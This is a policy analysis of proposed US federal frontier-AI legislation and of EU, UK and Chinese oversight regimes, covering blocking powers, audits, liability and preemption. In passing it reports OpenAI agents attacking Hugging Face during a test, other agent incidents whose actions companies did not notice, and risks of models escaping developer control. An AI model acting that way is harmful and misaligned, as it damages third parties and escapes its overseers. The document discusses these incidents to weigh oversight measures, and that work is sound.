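That first draft was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later split it up, and its rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July.

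FRONTIER sorts developers into three tiers. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It has to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It has to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
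- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It has to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses, to assess its risks continuously.

If a verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the limits on this power. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. The secretary must state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in the federal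 courts in Washington.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules and license the verification organisations. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, which is a weakness because they would cover fewer dangerous models as training methods improve.

Trahan has since revised the bill. According to her 19 November summary, the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it also extends incident reporting and requires disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to these changes, and no revised text had appeared by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

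### The federal proposals compared

Four other proposals would let officials stop a model. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) comes from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. A group of senators was also negotiating a bill in September but had published no text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

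The entries for SAFE and MONITOR come mainly from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A dash means that the main published accounts do not describe that point.

| | FRONTIER (July text) | SAFE | MONITOR | AI Kill Switch | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator** | New under secretary of commerce | Commerce Department, including its AI testing centre | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security | Under negotiation |
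| **Models covered** | Above 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models | Advanced models | Over $100 million in computing costs; a revenue test also applies | The most advanced |
| **Evaluator** | Auditors and licensed verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | None | Disputed |
| **Power to block** | Temporary emergency orders | Yes, for unacceptable danger, plus emergency orders | No release without approval | Slowdown or shutdown in an emergency | Yes, extent undecided |
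| **Internal deployment** | Risk reports and emergency orders | Tests beforehand | – | Not covered unless others can use the system | – |
| **Liability** | None in the sponsors' summary | For a model's unintended actions against third parties | – | – | Duty of care |
| **Maximum penalties** | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order | Civil penalties, amount not reported | – | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order | – |
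| **Appeal** | Hearing, then federal courts | "Due process", according to the sponsors | – | – | Federal court |
| **State law** | No new state duties on the same subjects | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | – | Overridden |
| **Start** | Rules in 180 days, frameworks and audits after a year | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | – | Rules in 90 days | – |

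### Should a model need approval before release?

MONITOR would keep an advanced model off the market until the government approves it, so the developer would have to wait if the agency were understaffed or undecided. Under FRONTIER, the model could be sold unless the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, so the public would be exposed if officials were slow to act. In 2025, before this year's bills, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department before a model could be deployed (see Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

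Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A formal system would at least give developers a decision they could dispute. But it would also apply to every advanced model, including the many that turn out to be harmless. The First Amendment problems with licensing would be greatest for open-weight models.

FRONTIER would have changed how the government handled Fable 5 in June. Commerce could have acted just as fast, since a provisional order needs only a preliminary finding, and the order could have lasted 45 days, longer than the model was off the market. But the department would have had to tell Anthropic what was wrong and how to fix it, and show a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A bypass that helped users find software flaws might not have met that standard.

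The bill would also make these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not send another export-control letter on those grounds, but they could still cite different grounds, such as use by a foreign army.

FRONTIER offers the least protection against dangerous open-weight models, especially those from smaller companies. Developers below the top tier have no verification organisation to warn of dangers, and they may publish their report on a new model when they release it. The government could therefore learn of a danger on the same day the weights become available to download. Requiring approval before release would prevent this for American developers, but not for Chinese ones.

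### Fixed standards or audited promises

SAFE would require models to meet government safety standards. FRONTIER sets minimum requirements for a developer's own framework rather than binding federal safety standards for models. Outsiders then check whether the developer follows the framework and whether the framework is good enough.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* considers this one of the bill's main strengths, because technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. This is a good argument against naming particular tests in a law, but it is less persuasive against SAFE if an agency sets the standards and can revise them.

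The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives verification organisations a standard for acceptable risk mitigation, which must be enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but had a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass, even though the developer and its customers would get most of the benefits while other people bore most of the harm. A government standard could instead cap the probability of a catastrophe, whatever the benefits.

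Under the bill, a verification organisation loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the organisation a reason to be strict, but the penalty comes only after a failure, and the developer is also its customer.

### Would the bills have reached the Hugging Face attack?

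Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill as a "commonsense safeguard" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

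But the bill probably would not have covered the attack. Broadband Breakfast notes that a covered incident must occur outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties. The attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

The revenue test may leave another gap. If a company offers a system to others, the bill covers it only if the system earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and a model released this year has no earnings from last year. Whether the bill covers a new model therefore depends on whether "system" means a single model or a whole product line such as Claude, which CISA would have to decide when it writes the rules.

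FRONTIER would have required OpenAI to report the attack as a loss of control. The commerce secretary could also have restricted OpenAI's internal use of the model if the danger had met the bill's standard. But OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents were responsible, so it could not have reported this during that time. SAFE's embedded government evaluators might have noticed sooner. SAFE's tests before internal deployment would have helped only if OpenAI had run them before the hacking evaluation and the tests themselves had been secure.

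### SAFE's speed limit

SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre make developers set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. The centre could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

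A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce, because a developer can count its chips before training starts. But developers would have a strong incentive to get more out of each chip, so the risk might keep growing. A limit on capabilities would address the risk more directly, but it would require an agreed measure of capability, and existing tests quickly become too easy for new models.

Other lawmakers want to start by measuring how well AI systems can develop new models on their own. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the testing centre track this ability. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development.

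SAFE's biggest problem is that most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. If Congress passed the law in mid-2027, the limits would take effect at the start of 2029, perhaps after the acceleration they are meant to prevent.

The delay gives the agency time it needs to hire experts, write standards and place evaluators in companies. FRONTIER sets much shorter deadlines, but none of the nine sections in its sponsors' summary provides money or special hiring powers. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre. SAFE's emergency orders would offer some protection during the delay, but only against dangers that somebody has already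 recognised. A better compromise might be to require reports on automated research immediately and impose the limits later.

### Fines and lawsuits

FRONTIER's largest fine, $10 million per violation per day, would take a much larger share of revenue from some developers than others. A company that just qualifies as very large, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so a single violation would cost it more than twice its daily revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and would lose only about 7% of it. That company might decide that keeping a successful model on sale was worth the fine, which is probably one reason the bill also makes wilful violations a crime.

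SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim might need to show only that the model attacked it and that the developer hadn't intended this. The Senate draft would instead require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. A developer whose model caused harm could presumably defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. SAFE's rule therefore gives developers a stronger incentive to find precautions that nobody has thought of yet, but it could also make them pay for accidents they couldn't realistically have prevented.

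### What the developers propose

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June. It would write the main state laws into a federal statute, override the states and strengthen the federal testing centre, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The government would have to test models before release but could not block their release. Officials who learned that a model was dangerous might therefore be unable to stop its release unless they used export controls or other laws written for different purposes.

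In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill uses the same figures as FRONTIER: 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. FRONTIER lets the secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers better against political abuse, but it could delay the response to an emergency by days.

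Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The company had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

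On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something considerably stronger. Common Dreams lists his main ideas:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. Developers may have to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to build its successor.
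5. Developers have to meet safety thresholds before they make their models more advanced.

He also wants to leave states largely free to adopt stronger protections.

The waiting period limits how quickly AI models could build their successors. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit concerned with AI safety, considers this too fast. Whether he is right depends on how much each generation improves on the last. The limit would also be looser in practice, because a developer could keep using its older models for research during the wait.

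Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to the whole approach. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval would let companies carry on as before with official endorsement. This is a serious objection to relying on tests alone, but it applies less to the waiting period, which doesn't depend on test results.

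Bullock liked much of the essay but doubts Anthropic means it, because the only federal bill the company had supported was the weaker one from October. The simplest test is whether Anthropic now lobbies for SAFE or MONITOR.

### Charters and a ban

Some proposals would regulate AI companies or ban the technology. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, wants to require AI companies to hold a public charter, much as national banks do. Under her proposal, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones would need it from a new authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency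 shutdown.

Charters would cover internal deployment better than a rule on releasing models does, since a company would need a charter before it sold anything. But Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, does not define "AI company". It also covers copyright, union representation and the ownership of data centres, so it would draw many more opponents than a safety bill. If Congress voted on individual companies, they would be likely to lobby it, and the majority might punish a company that had criticised it.

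Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops such a system. A ban avoids the need to judge each model's safety, but somebody would still have to decide which models surpass human capabilities, and current models already do in some fields but not others. A ban in one country also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. Amodei similarly argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first.

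### Should federal law replace state law?

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has caused more conflict than any safety provision. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Democratic Representative Scott Peters supports FRONTIER because it offers uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork". According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the June draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, criticised its preemption clause, Hendrix reports. Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, called that draft the best federal framework so far but thought its preemption clause made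 it harmful on balance.

The argument that state laws create a burdensome patchwork isn't very strong for frontier models at present. The laws resemble each other, and their main duties fall on a few companies with revenue above $500 million, which can follow the strictest deadline everywhere. The argument could become stronger if a large state such as California required licences. A developer could hardly release a model in every state except California, so California's legislature would in effect decide for the whole country.

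The bills have moved away from preemption since the summer. The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, and the July bill would bar new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER would all let states go further. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Maloy, wants to leave room for Utah's own rules, so the dispute is not strictly partisan.

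### Prospects in the new Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a House vote in December on a package that included FRONTIER. Lieu wants his bill passed before the session ends. Now that Trahan and Obernolte disagree about state law, FRONTIER at least seems unlikely to pass in time.

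In January Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House on their own, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. That looks possible, because Hawley has already proposed mandatory testing, and two other Republicans, Senate majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, took part in the September negotiations on a blocking power. But the draft from those negotiations would have overridden state laws, which Democrats may no longer accept. A deal might let federal law replace state rules on a few narrow subjects in return for stronger federal powers.

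The president is a bigger obstacle. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* notes that Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They could try to attach AI rules to a bill he wants to sign, such as the annual defence bill, which lawmakers are already trying to use to limit chip exports. Trump might also accept a narrow law, since his own accord with the companies states that its promises may one day need to become law.

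Democrats also face a dilemma, because FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR would all give new powers to the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter to Anthropic. Trump's appointees would exercise those powers until January 2029. Members who distrust the administration may therefore insist on the hearings, deadlines and judicial review that FRONTIER specifies.

A law on disclosure, incident reporting and outside audits has the best chance of passing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. Licensing and limits on the pace of development have much less support so far, though public opinion may increase it. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates, Lau and colleagues report.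 They think the states may act faster than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and New York's law takes effect two days before the new Congress meets.

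## How do the European Union, the United Kingdom and China oversee frontier AI?

Congress is still debating whether federal officials should be able to stop a frontier model. The European Union already has that power, though it normally acts only after release. China requires companies to get official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public. The United Kingdom tests models before release with their developers' agreement, but has no AI law that would let it stop one.

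### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which means a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU's market or society. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. It can change the threshold too, and says it is reviewing it.

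A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it, so the Commission may hear about a model before it is finished. *Article 52* lets the developer argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, while the US list of covered frontier models is secret.

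The text of the law in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* then gives the developer four main duties:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

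These risks are broader than the hacking skills the American order covers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts filled in much of the detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. A developer that signs its safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, to send the AI Office a report on each new model around the time of release, and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets its duties by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and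 the French developer Mistral have signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

Under these rules, developers decide whether their own testing is adequate and can release a model without official approval, though the Commission can disagree later. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers still choose what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible. This would make companies easier to compare, but officials would still have to judge whether a particular choice was a good one.

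### How the Commission could stop a model

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, examine the model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to do this to check whether the developer complies with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the examiners were doing. This is far more access than most outside evaluators get, but it will help only if the Commission has enough skilled people to use it.

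The European Commission's *Article 93* then lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it. If the developer offers binding commitments instead, the Commission can accept them and close the matter. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation would have to last 150 days to cost the company that much.

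In an emergency, the Commission can act faster. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets it keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. The second condition may make little difference in practice, because the duty to reduce systemic risks is so broad that a very dangerous model would probably breach it.

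A developer might also challenge the emergency power itself. The Commission based the regulation on two articles of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A court would have to decide whether the power to block a release counts as a detailed arrangement. The June letter to Anthropic raised a similar problem in the United States, where officials also used a general provision to act quickly.

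### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies.

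All the developers had answered the safety questions by early November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's agent incidents, asking how many there had been, which affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed.

The companies had filed reports, as the Act requires. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A duty to report can't fix that, because companies can only report what they have noticed.

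Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. But Article 55 expressly mentions risks that stem from a model's development, and Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life. The developers' argument is much stronger for a model that never left the laboratory than for one that was already on sale at the time of the incident.

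The Commission was still gathering information on 24 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It had not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these rules. This is partly deliberate, because technical talks with developers remain the Commission's "first tool of choice" and its formal powers are for cases where talks fail (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

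Limited capacity may be another reason. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU teams inside the developers. Until such measures are in place, the Commission will depend mostly on what companies tell it.

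### The United Kingdom: access without a statute

The British government has taken almost the opposite approach, building a testing body first and putting off legislation. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. The body now called UK AISI has since arranged access with individual companies.

These arrangements have given UK AISI considerable access to frontier models. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch and examined GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. It also publishes many of its results, while its American counterpart, which is backed by an executive order, has largely stopped doing so.

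Each developer decides how much access to give UK AISI. In its sabotage tests, UK AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5. A developer that expected a bad result could offer less access, or none. If UK AISI concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could warn the developer, ministers and the public, but no AI statute would let a minister delay the launch.

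In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no such bill. A week later, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its proposal goes well beyond frontier models.

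The best argument for waiting to legislate is that nearly all the developers are foreign and cooperate willingly. If a law made launching in Britain slow or risky, some might launch there later and share only what the law required. That is a reason to avoid a burdensome law, but it hardly counts against a short one that guaranteed UK AISI the access it already gets and let a minister suspend a dangerous model for a few weeks. Such a law would mainly affect a developer that had stopped cooperating, which the present system can't handle.

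### China: clearance before launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities from any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. A company can't lawfully open such a service to the public until it has completed the filing, so the filing works much like a licence. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The authorities can also suspend a service later.

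A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks the companies have to test for, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, trade secret breaches and privacy violations. A company must check a sample of at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must pass.

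The standard requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of another set that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model that refused every sensitive question would fail. Officials also test the models with their own questions rather than relying only on the company's figures, the Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create 'socialist' AI* (2024).

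Catastrophic risk gets much less attention. The same standard recommends caution with AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and monitoring for misuse to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these risks. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 covers loss of control and weapons in more detail, but it is not binding. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they largely exclude internal deployment, where a model could do serious damage even if no customer uses it.

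China's most recent rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions, and have little to do with hacking or weapons. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, get a guardian's consent before giving children emotional companionship, and bring in a human when a user talked about suicide. Before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that the two companies would disable these agents. Their response shows that Chinese regulators can make large companies withdraw features quickly.

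### Which system works best?

| | EU | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval before release** | Not required | Not required | Required for most public services |
| **Who can stop a model** | The Commission | Nobody, under AI-specific law | The internet regulator and other authorities |
| **When** | Usually after release; earlier in an emergency | – | Before launch or later |
| **On what grounds** | Breach of the Act or systemic risk | – | Mostly forbidden content and other breaches of the service rules |
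| **Internal deployment** | Disputed | Only if the developer agrees | Largely exempt |
| **Frontier models known to have been stopped under these rules** | None | None | No public record of refusals |

There isn't enough evidence to rank the three systems. Nobody has shown that models are safer because of the AI Act, and the same American models are on sale in the EU and the UK, so comparing the two markets reveals little. China doesn't publish the filings it rejects or disclose how much companies changed their models to pass.

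One result is at least suggestive. In the joint assessment by CAISI and UK AISI, the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not block any of the tasks on building cyberattacks. A developer can evidently operate under China's strict rules on content and still release a model with weak protection against hacking. (This is only one model, and the filing covers the service in China rather than the weights that foreigners download.)

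UK AISI has the best public record of finding out what models can do, and China has the clearest record of keeping unapproved services off the market. The Commission has stronger formal inspection powers than either the UK or the US government, but it has barely used them.

### What can a government do about a model built abroad?

A government can shut out a foreign model. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and China's Interim Measures let authorities block foreign services that break the rules. European regulators have also restricted foreign services under older laws. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The authority issued a similar order against China's DeepSeek in January 2025. Both orders were based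 on privacy, and the safety of the model was a minor issue at most.

Recalls and exclusion orders work much less well for open-weight models. The AI Act does not exempt open-weight models with systemic risk, but a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. An exclusion order also doesn't protect a country from attackers elsewhere who use the same model.

A government can't make a foreign developer keep supplying a model. In June the US commerce secretary restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and customers in Europe and Asia lost access to both. Britain's early access to Fable 5 didn't prevent this, because testing a model doesn't entitle a government to continued access. The European Commission's power to order a model off the EU market doesn't extend to making a developer restore one.

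In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, written for an Indian newsletter, Reddy concludes that American oversight now raises questions of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without another country's permission. When Washington adopts a rule for its own security, it also determines what AI hospitals and banks can buy in countries without a frontier developer.

*Streit um KI-Souveränität in Europa*, which draws on Politico and Heise, describes a dispute in October among European companies over how to respond. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, says Europe must "build or surrender", and Jarek Kutylowski of the translation company DeepL also wants European models. Max Junestrand, whose company Legora sells AI tools to law firms, calls catching up "very wishful thinking" and would rather make money from the technology. Each position suits the executive's business,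 most obviously Mensch's, since Mistral is Europe's leading contender to build frontier models.

There is little public evidence that the June shutdown changed allied governments' plans. In mid-September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, still said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to benefit most from it. The reported arguments on both sides are also mostly about trade and profits.

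An ally could keep a good open-weight model on domestic hardware as a cheaper precaution than building a frontier model. Nobody could withdraw the model, and it would be only about four to six months behind the frontier. But the ally would still lack the newest tools when it most needed them for defence. Many of the best open-weight models are also Chinese, so it would have to check whether it could trust the one it chose.

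### Could countries accept each other's tests?

If several governments review the same model separately, the reviews take more work and can delay its release. Three 30-day reviews take 90 days if they run one after another. Under mutual recognition, each country would accept another's tests, as the EU and the United States already do for inspections of medicine factories.

The AI Act lets foreign bodies certify certain high-risk products if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this doesn't extend to general-purpose models, and no such agreement seems to exist for frontier models. Governments have instead run joint exercises through an international network of AI institutes since 2024, and Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3 together. Uuk describes an open letter that asks the EU to support Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board for AI. Virkkunen is pursuing global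 rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

Recognizing one another's test results would also make governments more likely to miss a dangerous model. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A single shared test would miss 20% of dangerous models, but if three governments tested independently, only 0.8% would get past all three. Independent testing would also flag more safe models, with about 27% flagged by at least one government, compared with 10% under a shared test. Real tests use similar methods and tend to make the same mistakes, so the differences would be smaller. Countries still have a good reason to share their results but keep running some tests of their own.

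Even sharing results would be difficult. The US threshold is classified, so other governments can't tell why a model fell above or below it. Allies may be reluctant to rely on the US testing centre's findings if they suspect that the White House has toned them down. The Commission would also have to consider whether UK AISI's agreements with developers affect the institute's independence, because under the implementing regulation it must look at an expert's contracts with developers over the previous 12 months.

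Governments would probably find it easiest to start cooperating on tests for cyber and biological risks, because they fear much the same things and the tests need rare expertise. They could agree on how to run a test and exchange the full records, and each could still decide for itself whether to allow the model. They are much less likely to agree on manipulation or acceptable content, since China's tests require a model to refuse questions that a European regulator would expect it to answer.

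## Does rivalry between states call for less oversight or for state control?

Many Americans who disagree about AI policy start from the same premise, that China may develop advanced AI before the United States does. Some conclude that the government should reduce its oversight of developers, and others that it should take control of them.

The arguments for less oversight and for state control both depend on there being a level of AI capability that gives whoever reaches it a lasting advantage. The usual candidate is AI that builds better AI at a compounding pace. Nobody has yet shown that this happens, but a government can't safely assume that it won't.

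### The case for standing aside

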